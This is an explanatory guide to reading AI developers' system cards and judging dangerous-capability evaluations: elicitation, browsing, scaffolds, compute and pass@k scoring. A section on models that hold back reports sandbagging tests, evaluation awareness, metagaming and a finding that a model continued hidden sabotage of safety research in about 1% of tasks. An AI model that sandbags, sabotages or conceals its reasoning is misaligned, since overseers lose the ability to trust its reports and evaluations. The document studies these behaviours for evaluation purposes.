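In cybersecurity, where gpt-oss had never refused, the training raised the score on professional challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. The model didn't try to use the browser in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Neither training gpt-oss on a stronger model's successful solutions nor letting it choose among several possible next steps added more than four percentage points.

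These results favour OpenAI's narrower rule. The easier steps produced most of the gain in capability, and removing the refusals took only one extra stage of training. The most demanding part was the specialist data, some of which, as Wallace and colleagues note, probably took more expertise to assemble than a novice attacker would have. They also lacked the capacity to fine-tune the rival models they used for comparison. The seven-figure budget is what they imagined an attacker having, not a report of what OpenAI spent. If a helpful-only model with a browser shows most of the capability that full fine-tuning would reveal, full fine-tuning before every release may not be worth the effort.

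But this is one study of one model, and gpt-oss had already been through a great deal of reinforcement learning, so the researchers expected only targeted gains. They say they might have missed some capability because their training data was small and patchy, with no examples of real zero-days, and their tools were basic compared with published scaffolds. Many of the model's cybersecurity failures were also mundane, such as misjudging time limits, garbling commands or abandoning promising approaches. An attacker with better software might fix some of these without any training. In that case, the study shows that fine-tuning was the wrong way to draw out gpt-oss's cybersecurity capability, and doesn't show that the model had reached its limit.

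Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune gpt-oss for AI self-improvement. They judged that it was not close to High in this category and that a little more training was unlikely to change that. They also thought its elicitation gap in this category was probably small, because OpenAI had already trained it on many software and research tasks. They may well be right about the gap, but they didn't measure it.

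Wallace and colleagues' comparison with o3 can show that gpt-oss is below High only if o3 is below High too. They used a helpful-only o3 in biology but did not fine-tune it for biology or hacking, so they compared gpt-oss at roughly its full capability with an o3 that might have been capable of more. This is a sensible way to test whether gpt-oss would make the world more dangerous than o3 already had, but it can't show that o3 itself belonged below High. If o3's rating was wrong, gpt-oss could score below o3 and still be High. By the time of the study, OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so the High threshold may not have been far above o3.

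The same reasoning applies whenever OpenAI rates a model by comparing it with an older one. The reader has to check the older model's card to see which version OpenAI tested.

### Models that hold back

A helpful-only model answers every question, but it might not answer as well as it can. Sandbagging is when a model performs worse on a test than it is able to, either by its own choice or because of how someone trained it. This is a worse problem for a below-threshold verdict than refusal, because refusals are visible in the transcript, while a deliberate mistake looks like any other mistake. Testers can count refusals as successes, but if they also counted every error that might be deliberate, every model would score 100%.

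OpenAI lists sandbagging in the framework as one of its Research Categories. It defines sandbagging as a model responding so differently in a test than in real conditions that the test is no longer valid. OpenAI suggests that testers either find an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging or use "a conservative upper bound of the model's non-sandbagged evaluation results". The second option means judging the model on an estimate of the highest score it might plausibly have reached if it had tried.

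OpenAI doesn't explain how to calculate such an upper bound. Testers might, for example, measure how far the model's score falls on harmless questions when it has a reason to fail, then add at least that much to its scores on dangerous questions. With any method, they would first have to notice that the model was sandbagging.

The most direct evidence in the GPT-5.6 card on whether the model tried comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception and scheming. In one assessment, Apollo gave Sol an incentive to answer questions incorrectly, and OpenAI reports that Sol's accuracy did not drop. So Sol didn't sandbag in response to that incentive on those questions, but a test that looks for a drop can't detect a model that underperforms all the time, with or without an incentive.

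In another of Apollo's sandbagging assessments, Sol was completely wrong about the purpose of the test in about 70% of samples. A model that misunderstands a test will struggle to fail it on purpose, so a good result is weak evidence of what it would do if it understood. Apollo also found that Sol remarked in its reasoning that it seemed to be in an alignment evaluation (a test of its behaviour, not its skill) in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warns that the lower rate could mean that Sol is less aware of being tested, or only that its awareness is harder to see.

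The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, studied a related behavior, whether Sol would deliberately do poor work when asked to help with AI safety research. It found no confirmed case in ordinary tasks. It then put Sol into tasks where sabotage had already begun, and Sol actively continued it in about 1% of them, the same rate as GPT-5.5. In 76% of those cases, Sol reasoned about the sabotage but didn't disclose it to the user. A reader would usually have missed the sabotage from the answers alone but would have had a good chance of catching it in the reasoning.

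Reading a model's reasoning is therefore probably the best check testers now have, but it depends on models being unable to disguise their thinking. OpenAI measures how well a model can control its reasoning by giving it a rule to follow as it reasons, such as avoiding certain words, and counting how often it complies. With about 5,000 tokens of reasoning, Sol complied 1.3% of the time, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5 and 0.7% for GPT-5.4. The rate is still low, but it has risen, and OpenAI says it is investigating why.

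OpenAI also searched Sol's reasoning for what it calls metagaming, where a model thinks about how it will be graded or monitored. It found more of this in Sol than in GPT-5.5 on a set of alignment tests, and it suggests treating affected tests much like tests whose questions a model has already seen in training. The searches covered alignment tests, training tasks and simulated everyday use. In its descriptions of the biology tests, OpenAI doesn't mention looking for signs that a model was holding back. To know whether Sol was trying when it scored 0.529 on the virus-packaging test, a reader would need a report on its reasoning during that test.

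## Check browsing, tools, scaffold and computing budget

A model that answers every question as well as it can may still score badly if it has to work without web access, with clumsy software or on a small computing budget. Attackers won't be bound by the conditions the testers chose. So once a reader knows which version of the model OpenAI tested, the next question is what resources it had and whether an attacker could easily give it more.

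### Browsing can inflate a score or hold it down

Web access gives a model useful background that attackers will also have, but it also lets the model look up the test answers, which testers call contamination.

Both effects appear in OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025). OpenAI built the deep research product on an early version of o3 trained to search the web and write reports. It ran many of its tests on the product twice, once with browsing and once without. At the time, two months before the current framework, OpenAI rated the product Medium in every category of the old scale.

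One test used more than 100 public capture-the-flag challenges. OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded. For the runs without browsing, it checked that every challenge was solvable offline and downloaded any software the model would need. The table shows the results for the version OpenAI released.

| Difficulty | No browsing, 12 attempts | Browsing, 12 attempts | Browsing, one attempt | Browsing, one attempt, copied answers removed |
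|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 82% | 92% | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| College | 55% | 91% | 56.8% | 39.0% |
| Professional | 47% | 70% | 29.6% | 17.7% |

When the model gets 12 attempts at each challenge, browsing appears to greatly improve its hacking, especially at college level. But in many attempts the model had found crucial steps, or the hidden string itself, in a write-up posted by someone who had solved the same challenge. OpenAI removed those attempts and, because some challenges no longer had 12 valid ones, measured the success rate of single attempts instead. The removal lowered that rate by almost a third at college level and by two fifths at professional level, which left it within the margin of error of the rate without browsing. OpenAI concluded that browsing might not be improving the model's hacking at all.

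That conclusion is reasonable, but removing attempts can bias the score in either direction. If the model searches most when it is stuck, dropping the attempts where it found help also drops many that would otherwise have failed, which makes the remaining score too high. The score could also be too low, if the model could have solved some of those challenges unaided. A cleaner method is to block the pages that contain the answers and run the challenges again. OpenAI said it was working on this, and on new tests that have never appeared online.

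For its verdict, OpenAI cautiously compared the uncorrected scores, copying included, with its threshold for High, and even these fell short. But this caution covered only contamination. OpenAI had also tuned the settings and tools by hand to get better results from a research version of the model that lacked the final safety training. It did this only for the runs without browsing, so no run combined this tuning with web access.

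Copied answers can be relevant to a real attack. Attackers break into systems through known flaws that the owner hasn't fixed, and instructions for using those flaws are often online. A model that can find and apply those instructions is useful to such an attacker. But nobody has posted instructions for exploiting a flaw that nobody has found, so copied answers don't show whether a model can find zero-days. A contaminated score is therefore poor evidence about Critical capability in cybersecurity, but it has some bearing on High.

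Turning browsing off avoids contamination but may hide what users can do with the model. SecureBio's virology questions had never appeared online, yet OpenAI reported that browsing raised the score on them because the model found useful information. Browsing also added four points on the tacit-knowledge test, which is unpublished too. That was the largest gain OpenAI quantified outside hacking. On published tests, where the model could have copied answers, browsing added three points on a set of questions about hazardous biology and nothing on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, or MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions.

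OpenAI reasonably took the similar scores with and without browsing on published tests as a sign that contamination had little effect there. They are weaker evidence that the web can't help with such tasks, because a model may just search badly. This is less of a concern for deep research than for most models, since OpenAI trained it to browse, whereas gpt-oss hardly used its browser in the hacking tests. Browsing can also hurt performance, as when deep research did worse with it than without it on coding questions from OpenAI's job interviews. Testers should run each test with and without browsing, check the transcripts for copied answers, and use the higher score.

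It is harder to tell what OpenAI did in its newer tests. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI says that Sol had web access in two of the biology tests. For the 63 public capture-the-flag challenges, it describes a Linux machine with hacking tools but doesn't mention web access. Sol scored 96.7% on these, and a reader can't tell whether it copied any answers. This hardly matters for Sol's High rating, because copying would only have made the model look more dangerous. It matters more for Terra and Luna, which OpenAI rated below Critical partly because they scored lower on these challenges.

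### Tools and the scaffold around them

A language model only produces text, so other software has to carry out its actions. In OpenAI's capture-the-flag tests, the model gets a Linux machine without a screen, with common hacking tools already installed, and a scaffold that connects the model to the machine. The scaffold gives the model a description of the challenge. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to write the next command. This continues until the model finds the hidden string or reaches a limit.

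A plain loop like this can fail for reasons that have little to do with hacking skill. A command may print more text than the model can take in, or wait for a keystroke that never comes. Over a long attempt, the model may lose track of what it has already tried. A better scaffold can shorten long outputs, stop commands that hang, keep notes, and make the model write a plan or check its work before submitting. Some scaffolds also split the job into several lines of work, as OpenAI's does in VulnLMP, its long-horizon cyber test.

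Readers can easily mistake a better scaffold for a better model. In the deep research card, OpenAI reports that the model scored 68% on SWE-bench Verified, 20 points higher than o1. But OpenAI ran o1 and its other older models with Agentless, a scaffold that gave them five tries at writing a fix, and ran its newer models with an internal scaffold for editing files and debugging step by step. The new scaffold probably accounts for some of the 20 points, but OpenAI doesn't say how many.

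On MLE-bench, OpenAI ran every model except deep research with AIDE, a scaffold specialised for machine-learning problems. It used its internal file-editing scaffold for deep research, which scored 11%. Deep research might have done better with AIDE, or OpenAI may have chosen the internal scaffold because it worked better. The choice was relevant to the model's rating, because OpenAI cited poor results on tests of machine-learning research as a reason for rating deep research below High in model autonomy, the old category closest to self-improvement. For other tasks in that category, such as setting up a server to run an AI model, OpenAI used a simple harness it had written for o1.

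Testers also decide how much information to give the model. OpenAI ran CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications, without giving GPT-5.6 the source code or a description of the flaw, so the model had to probe each application from outside. An attacker targeting open-source software would have the code. ExploitGym, a set of 869 known flaws, gives the model more help than it would get in real life. The model receives a description of each flaw and an input that already triggers it, and only has to turn these into a working attack. A low score on CVE-Bench could therefore understate the danger from a model, and a high score on ExploitGym could overstate it.

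The best evidence about a scaffold would be the same model's scores on the same test with two scaffolds, preferably from two teams. Outside evaluators provide some of this evidence. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, ran Sol with its own scaffold, but it also used its own challenges, so its results don't show how Sol would have done on OpenAI's tests with a different scaffold.

OpenAI's revised version of MLE-bench comes closest to showing how much a harness adds. It compares a model's ordinary solutions with strong ones produced by a harness with extra computing. If the ordinary solutions rank near the bottom, the harness is probably adding a lot. But this follows only if the same model produced both sets, and OpenAI doesn't say which model produced the strong ones.

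### Not every failure hides a capability

METR's tests of o1 are a good reason not to assume that a model that failed with a flawed set-up would have succeeded with a better one. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models complete long tasks on their own, tested an early version of o1 and classed about 70% of its failures as spurious, meaning that METR attributed them to something other than a basic lack of ability. A common example is a model not following the format for calling its tools.

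Some readers concluded that a little work on the scaffold would raise scores a lot. A member of METR's staff replied that the label "spurious" covered many problems that small changes to the scaffold probably wouldn't fix. In METR's experience with previous models, testers could fix about half of the spurious failures with a little effort.

The verdict can depend on whether all spurious failures are counted as successes or only half. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, the indicative threshold is 70, and testers class 42 of the 60 failures as spurious. If the model could have solved all 42, its true score is 82, above the threshold. If testers can fix only half, and the model then solves all of those tasks, its score is 61, still below the threshold. The second estimate is more realistic but may still be too high, because a model that gets past a tool error can still fail the task itself.

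The same person agreed with the broader worry that problems like these cause testers to underrate new models. METR had made substantial gains with o1-preview, o1's predecessor, in only a few days of work. Scaffolds such as AIDE also substantially improved o1-preview's coding after its release, though METR hadn't seen groundbreaking advances from better scaffolding.

These gains show that a rating made in the first days after a model is ready is likely to be too low. How far too low depends on how many failures the testers traced to the set-up, how many of those they fixed, and whether they then ran the test again. Readers can't tell any of this from a card that gives only a final score.

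### Reasoning effort and the shape of the curve

A model's computing budget includes how long it thinks before each step, how many tokens it can use per attempt, how many hours it has, and what hardware it runs on. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model thinks. More thinking usually helps on problems where the model can notice and correct its own mistakes, but it takes longer and costs more.

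A single score doesn't show how performance changes with reasoning effort, so OpenAI published curves for GPT-5.6 that do. It says these give a fuller picture of what a model can do and how much effort it takes. For some cyber tests, it plotted the success rate against the number of tokens the model produced. It also estimated cost and waiting time by simulation, and warned that real figures could differ substantially.

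The part of a score-versus-cost curve that matters depends on the threshold. The High threshold in cybersecurity is largely about attacking at scale, so a model that does fairly well at low cost may be more dangerous than its top score suggests. For the Critical threshold, the most expensive end matters most, because the question is what the model can do for someone who will pay for the best result.

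If the curve is still rising at its last point, the testers stopped too early to find the model's limit, and an attacker with a larger budget would probably get a higher score. How much this matters depends on the slope and the distance to the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50%, the model scores 40% at the largest budget, and the last doubling of the budget added five points. At that rate, the model would reach the threshold after two more doublings, or four times the budget, which many attackers could manage. If the last doubling had added only half a point, it would take 20 more doublings, or about a million times the budget. This estimate probably exaggerates the risk, because gains tend to shrink, but it shows roughly whether extra computing could overturn the verdict.

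A flat curve is more reassuring, but not always. Sol's curve on the capture-the-flag challenges has almost no room to rise above 96.7%, so it would look flat even if Sol could solve much harder ones. A curve can also flatten well below 100% because the scaffold limits the model. For example, thinking longer doesn't help when a command has hung. If the score falls at the highest effort, as it sometimes did when OpenAI's models tried to improve a small AI model, the testers should use the peak score.

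Limits that aren't shown on the horizontal axis, such as running time, matter too. OpenAI ran ExploitGym with a two-hour limit and again with a six-hour limit, so a reader can compare the two curves to see whether the time limit held the models back. It ran PostTrainBench Lite, the test of improving a small AI model, only with a five-hour limit, while the full version allows ten. The shorter limit is a sensible way to save time when comparing models, but a researcher using the model to speed up real work would not have to stop after five hours.

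When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, it allowed 50 million tokens per attempt on short hacking tasks and 100 million on simulated attacks against whole networks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), performance was still improving up to those limits, and the institute noted that higher limits would improve it further. In one simulation, a 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours, GPT-5.5 succeeded in one of ten attempts. That rate understates what the model could do with a larger budget.

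The institute's limits are useful because they are numbers. OpenAI says only that it used "high test-time-compute configurations" for VulnLMP, which doesn't tell the reader how much an attacker would have to spend to do better.

### When a cheaper setting stands in for a stronger one

OpenAI also sells settings that use more computing than the ones it tests most. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, with extra parallel computing. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro's. The table shows four of the tests it ran on both. The protein and DNA figures come from the GPT-5.6 card.

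| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | Below 80% | 81.67% |
| Biochemistry knowledge | 32.32% | 39.26% |
| Predicting which proteins bind | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Designing DNA sequences | 13.82% | 16.5% |

Pro made no useful difference on the protein test and a small one on the DNA test, and both scores were far below the indicative thresholds with or without it. The tacit-knowledge result matters more, because Pro scored 81.67%, above the 80% threshold, while GPT-5.5 scored below it. On a test of 60 questions, 81.67% is 49 right answers and 80% is 48, so Pro passed by one question. OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.5 excludes refusals, and it is unclear whether the figure for Pro does too, so part of the difference may come from the scoring.

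How close Pro's biochemistry gain came to prompting further investigation depends on how it is measured. OpenAI had decided in advance that a 30% jump over GPT-5.4, which scored 30.97%, would call for further investigation. It counted the jump in percentage points, so Pro's gain of 8.29 points fell far short of 30. Relative to GPT-5.4's score, however, Pro gained about 27%, which is just under 30%. GPT-5.5 itself gained 1.35 points, or about 4%.

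These differences did not affect the verdict, because OpenAI had already decided to treat GPT-5.5 as High in biology. But they suggest a rule for when testing the standard setting is enough: its score should be much further from the threshold than Pro's usual gain, and if it is close, Pro needs its own test. Among the tests for Critical in biology, GPT-5.5 came closest to the threshold on the virus-packaging test, which is the only one of the three for which OpenAI's table leaves out Pro.

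OpenAI had good reason to skip Pro on the capture-the-flag challenges, because GPT-5.5 had already saturated them. It gives no Pro results for the simulated network attacks and doesn't mention Pro when discussing the self-improvement tests. The self-improvement gap is harder to justify, because OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 below High in that category and the threshold concerns its own researchers, who could presumably use Pro whenever they liked.

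OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that the company ran no self-improvement tests on the new version of Sol because that version performed much like July's on several intelligence evaluations. The August self-improvement rating therefore rests on July's tests and has all their weaknesses, including the five-hour limit.

### What to look for in the card

The table lists the details a reader needs about each test OpenAI used to rate a model below a danger threshold. If OpenAI leaves out a detail, the last column gives the assumption to make.

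| Setting | What OpenAI should disclose | What to assume if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing | Whether the model had web access; the scores with and without it; whether the questions or answers are online; how testers looked for copied answers and what they did with them | Web access could raise the score |
| Tools | The software and information the model had, and anything an attacker would have that the model lacked | An attacker's machine would be better equipped |
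| Scaffold | Who built it and for which model; whether anyone tried another; how many failures testers blamed on the set-up, and how many they fixed before rerunning the test | A few days of work would improve the score |
| Computing budget | The reasoning effort, the limits on tokens and time, and the hardware; the scores at several budgets, with the last two far enough apart to show a slope; whether the strongest setting on sale took the test | The score was still rising when the test ended |

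## Check how repeated attempts were scored

A model that fails a task may succeed on another try, so testers usually run each task several times and combine the results into one score. The method of combining them can change the score more than any of the settings in the table above. For example, deep research's score on the professional hacking challenges more than doubled when OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded, instead of scoring single attempts.

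### Four scoring rules

Testers call one complete attempt at a task a rollout. The simplest score, pass@1, is the share of rollouts that succeed. Testers can run a task 100 times and still report pass@1. The extra rollouts make the estimate more precise but don't systematically raise it.

Under pass@k, the model gets credit if at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened in the others. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>k</sup>, so:

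pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>k</sup>

If *p* is 5%, the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts is 46%. If *p* is 1%, it is 11%.

Best-of-n means making n attempts and submitting only the one that a checker scores highest. The score is pass@n multiplied by the chance that the checker picks a correct attempt when there is at least one, so a perfect checker gives the same result as pass@n.

That second factor can be small. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested OpenAI's early Codex models on 164 short programming problems. One version solved 37.7% of them with a single attempt at each. When it made 100 attempts at each problem, at least one worked for 77.5% of problems. But when the researchers chose one of those attempts without running any tests, by taking the one to which the model had assigned the highest average probability,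 they solved only 44.5%. They therefore picked a working program for about 57% of the problems where they had one.

A majority vote, also called consensus, takes the most common answer from k attempts. It only works where answers can match exactly, as in multiple-choice tests. For a question with two possible answers and an odd k, the chance of a correct vote is the chance that more than half the attempts are right:

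consensus@k = Σ C(k, j) *p*<sup>j</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>k−j</sup>, summed over every j greater than k/2

Here C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from k. With five votes, the score of a model that is right 60% of the time rises to 68%, and the score of one that is right 40% of the time falls to 32%. Under pass@5, the second model would score 92%. Voting can correct occasional mistakes, but not ones that the model usually makes. Wallace and colleagues found that voting didn't improve gpt-oss's score on the tacit-knowledge test, so most of the model's errors there were probably consistent.

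The 80% indicative threshold on that test comes from a vote among human experts, with OpenAI scoring their most common answer to each question. The median individual expert scored 57%, according to OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024). A model can therefore outscore most of the experts and still be well below the threshold.

### Estimating pass@k from a batch of attempts

Testers don't know *p*, so they estimate pass@k from the attempts they have. If they make exactly k attempts and check whether any succeeded, each task scores either 0% or 100%, and the result depends heavily on luck. Dividing successes by attempts and putting the answer into the formula gives a biased estimate, as Chen and colleagues show.

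Their alternative is to make n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the successes, c. They then calculate what share of all possible groups of k attempts contains at least one success:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

This estimate is unbiased, meaning it would average out to the true value if testers repeated the whole exercise many times. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that one batch of attempts is enough to calculate pass@1, pass@10 and pass@100, so a developer that reports only one of them could usually report the others without running the evaluation again.

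The table shows what each method gives for pass@12 after 16 attempts at one task.

| Successes in 16 attempts | pass@1 | pass@12, from the simple formula | pass@12, unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 6% | 54% | 75% |
| 2 | 13% | 80% | 95% |
| 3 | 19% | 92% | 99% |

The 75% is the chance, 12 in 16, that a random group of 12 attempts includes the one that worked. A single success therefore gives the model most of the credit for the task. If all 16 attempts fail, it gets no credit under any of the methods.

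### Why a benchmark's average can't go into the formula

Pass@12 can't be reliably calculated from an average pass@1 score alone, because success rates differ between problems. Chen and colleagues report that Codex solved one problem in 90% of attempts and another in 0.5%. On a benchmark of just those two problems, its average pass@1 would be about 45%, and calculating pass@12 from that average would give 99.9%. The real figure would be 53%, because 12 attempts make Codex almost certain to solve the first problem but raise its chance of solving the second only to 6%.

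The formula assumes that all the tasks are equally hard. When they aren't, many of the extra attempts go to tasks the model would have solved anyway. If attempts are independent, applying the formula to an average success rate gives an upper limit on pass@k, and the true figure may be far lower.

The gap is large on real benchmarks too. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an overview of that model's launch, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on its first attempt and 68.7% within four. The formula gives 96% for four attempts. Sol presumably solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, and the average can't show which tasks are which.

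Wallace and colleagues estimated how far gpt-oss could get by retrying professional capture-the-flag challenges. They fitted a curve in which k attempts count as only k<sup>α</sup> independent ones, so if α were 0.5, 100 attempts would count as ten. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach a 75% success rate. They call the method naive. One reason for caution is that the curve approaches 100% with enough attempts, even if gpt-oss would never solve some of the challenges. In that case, the real number of attempts needed would be higher, and 75% might be out of reach.

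### Which rule matches which attacker

Allowing many attempts makes sense when an attacker can easily check whether each one worked and loses nothing by failing. Someone looking for a flaw in a web browser can install a copy and test each exploit against it. Wallace and colleagues think well-resourced attackers may be able to make hundreds of attempts this way, for example when searching open-source code for flaws. Even pass@12 is too strict for such an attacker, who can keep trying after 12 attempts.

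Such an attacker also has two advantages that pass@k doesn't measure. Each attempt in a test normally starts afresh, whereas an attacker can read a failed attempt and begin the next one from where it went wrong. They can also adjust the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for a small Codex model was 0.2 with one attempt and 0.8 with 100, because more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. If testers use the settings that work best for a single attempt when they run many, they will probably underestimate what a persistent attacker could do.

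Failed attempts on a live network leave traces that defenders can find, so an attacker may get only a few tries. Wallace and colleagues expect that needing hundreds of attempts would deter people trying to stay unseen. A score based on one or a few attempts better reflects the conditions such an attacker faces.

In biology, checking an answer can mean running a laboratory experiment, which takes materials, time and skill. A novice who gets 12 different answers about why an experiment failed, one of them correct, has to find out which one it is. If the next experiment also fails, the novice may not know whether the advice was wrong or they made a mistake. Pass@1 or a vote is therefore a better measure for novices than pass@12. Pass@12 would also be meaningless on a multiple-choice test, because someone guessing at random among four options would be right at least once 97% of the time. An expert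 with a working laboratory can test several answers side by side, so a small k is reasonable for the Critical threshold.

Research on AI itself is somewhere in between. In its *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, OpenAI (2025) explains that it scores models on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs, by pass@1 because an engineer fixing a bug doesn't know in advance which tests the fix must pass. That reason is fair for bug fixing but less convincing for tasks such as making a program run faster, where a researcher can time ten versions and keep the best. OpenAI's newer machine-learning test partly allows for this by letting a model submit up to three solutions and see each one's score.

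### What OpenAI's cards use

For capture-the-flag challenges, OpenAI has favoured the generous rule. In the o1 card it gave the model 12 attempts at each challenge, with up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt. In the o3 card it made 16 attempts and reported "the pass@12 metric over the best set of rollouts". It doesn't explain why it chose 12 or what "best set" means. If OpenAI picked the 12 most successful of the 16 attempts, one success in 16 would earn full credit, so the score would really be pass@16. For a challenge that the model solves 5% of the time, that would raise the expected score from 46% to 56%. Either way, the rule makes a model look more dangerous than pass@1 would, which is the safer error when the model is rated below a threshold. By this measure o3 solved 59% of the professional challenges, and OpenAI still rated it below High.

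The GPT-5.6 card is less clear because OpenAI doesn't give the number of attempts or the value of k for its 63 harder challenges. Sol's score of 96.7% doesn't match any whole number of challenges out of 63, so OpenAI may have averaged over several attempts or left some challenges out.

On CVE-Bench, the set of known flaws in web applications, OpenAI used the strict rule, making three attempts at each of 34 challenges and reporting pass@1. It says it wants to measure whether the model can find flaws consistently, because consistency affects how much an attacker must spend to find a flaw and may help the model evade defences that look for large numbers of attempts.

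Both reasons are sound if the attacker can only work on the live target. But an attacker who can install the same application can practise undetected on a private copy, then use the exploit once on the real target. For widely available software, pass@1 therefore understates what an attacker could do. This made no difference to GPT-5.6, because OpenAI rated all three models High. If OpenAI uses pass@1 to support a rating below High, a reader should also ask for pass@k.

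In the two pass-or-fail biology tests for Critical, OpenAI used pass@1 for designing DNA sequences and pass@4 for predicting which proteins bind, without explaining the difference. Computer models score the DNA designs, so an expert with similar models could generate many designs and submit the best. Pass@1 therefore probably understates what the expert could achieve. Four attempts seem reasonable for the protein test, but it's unclear from OpenAI's description what counts as a pass. Each question has five candidates, only one of which binds. Random guessing would be right at least once in four attempts 59% of the time, about twice the 30% indicative threshold, yet Sol scored 7.6%. The model may often have named several candidates and got no credit, since OpenAI doesn't tell it how many bind, or "pass@4" may have a stricter meaning here than usual.

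The virus-packaging test has no pass or fail, so none of the four rules applies directly. The closest equivalent to a vote would be averaging the predictions from several attempts, which often improves a ranking. OpenAI reports one figure for Sol and doesn't say whether it tried this.

The table compares the rules. The last column shows how each affects the verdict, compared with scoring single attempts.

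| Card and test | Rule | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| o1, capture-the-flag | 12 attempts, any success counts | Makes a higher rating more likely |
| o3, capture-the-flag | 16 attempts, pass@12 | Makes a higher rating more likely |
| o3, simulated networks | 16 or 30 attempts, pass@12 unless the model was given solution code | Makes a higher rating more likely, if there is any success |
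| GPT-5.6, capture-the-flag | Not stated | Unknown |
| GPT-5.6, CVE-Bench | 3 attempts, pass@1 | None, but understates an attacker who can retry |
| GPT-5.6, protein binding | pass@4, number of attempts not stated | Makes a higher rating more likely, if OpenAI uses the usual definition |
| GPT-5.6, DNA design | pass@1, number of attempts not stated | None, but understates an expert who can select the best design |

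Labels can also be wrong. The o1 card reports models' results on online laboratory tasks, such as ordering DNA, in columns headed "pass@10", but its caption calls the same figures success rates over ten rollouts. The columns include values such as 10% and 17%, which can't be pass@10 scores because the pass@10 for one task with ten attempts is always 0% or 100%. Nor can 17% be a success rate over exactly ten attempts. One model ordered the DNA in 10% of attempts. If OpenAI made ten attempts, that model's pass@10 was 100%. OpenAI concluded that models couldn't yet automate these tasks, which is reasonable if the user needs reliability but less so if the user is willing to try ten times.

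When one success is enough for a challenge to count as solved, models' scores are comparable only if each model had the same number of attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card reports that Sol solved all 22 of Irregular's short hacking challenges at least once. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 20 of 22, although Astra's average success rate on Irregular's longer scenarios was 59%, against 27% for Sol. Astra is unlikely to be the weaker hacker, so its lower score on the short challenges may reflect fewer attempts or worse luck.

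### When the model never succeeds

Many below-threshold verdicts depend on tests that the model failed every time. The natural reading is that the model can't do the task, but a small number of failures is compatible with a fairly high success rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that the failures leave plausible, known as the one-sided 95% bound:

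highest plausible *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

| Failures in a row | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |

OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini 16 times each on an easy simulated network and 30 times each on a harder one modelled on an online shop. Neither model solved either network unless OpenAI supplied code for the solution. On the easy network, the true success rate could still have been as high as about 17%, which would give an attacker a better than even chance of success within four attempts. A true rate of 1% would produce 16 straight failures 85% of the time, yet an attacker who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once 63% of the time. Reporting pass@12 doesn't help, because zero successes in 16 runs gives a score of 0% whatever the model's chance of succeeding on a seventeenth.

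The bound is the worst case that the data allow, and the true rate may well be zero. The best way to judge is to look at how the attempts failed, using the milestones that OpenAI recorded for each model. On the online shop, without help, the models didn't get very far, which makes a hidden success rate of 10% hard to believe. On the easy network, o4-mini reached every milestone and failed only to carry out the final exploit properly, so its zero is much less reassuring, though the two scores look the same in a table.

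Failing many different tasks lowers the upper bound on a model's average success rate more than the upper bound on its success rate for the easiest task. If a model fails five tasks 16 times each, its average success rate is probably below 4%, but it could still succeed 17% of the time on one of them. An attacker who can choose the target would choose that task.

### Confidence intervals on small tests

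OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for its pass@1 scores in the o3 card. It calculates them with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random sample from the attempts recorded for each task, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score each time. The interval covers the middle 95% of these scores.

OpenAI warns that this bootstrap method can make the intervals too narrow for small tests, especially when a model nearly always or nearly never solves a task. If a model failed a task every time, every redraw consists of failures, and the method treats its success rate as exactly zero. The bootstrap is therefore least reliable for the results most often used to support a below-threshold rating. The pass@12 intervals in the gpt-oss study have a related problem, and Wallace and colleagues say they can be skewed. If a model solved a task once in 12 attempts, about 35% of redraws miss that success,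 while a task with no successes can never gain one. The lower end of the interval therefore moves much more easily than the upper end, but ruling out danger depends on the upper end. Wallace and colleagues also label the interval 95%, but they describe taking the 5th and 95th percentiles, which would give a 90% interval.

As OpenAI notes, the method doesn't fully capture the differences between tasks either. Suppose a model scores 50% on a test the size of CVE-Bench, with 34 tasks and three attempts at each. If it has a 50% chance of solving each task on every attempt, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. If it always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, the repeated attempts add no information, and its score on a new set of similar tasks could differ by about 17 points. The bootstrap would give an interval of zero width in this second case. OpenAI reports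 that the GPT-5.6 models did "slightly better" than earlier ones on CVE-Bench, and a small difference there could easily be due to chance.

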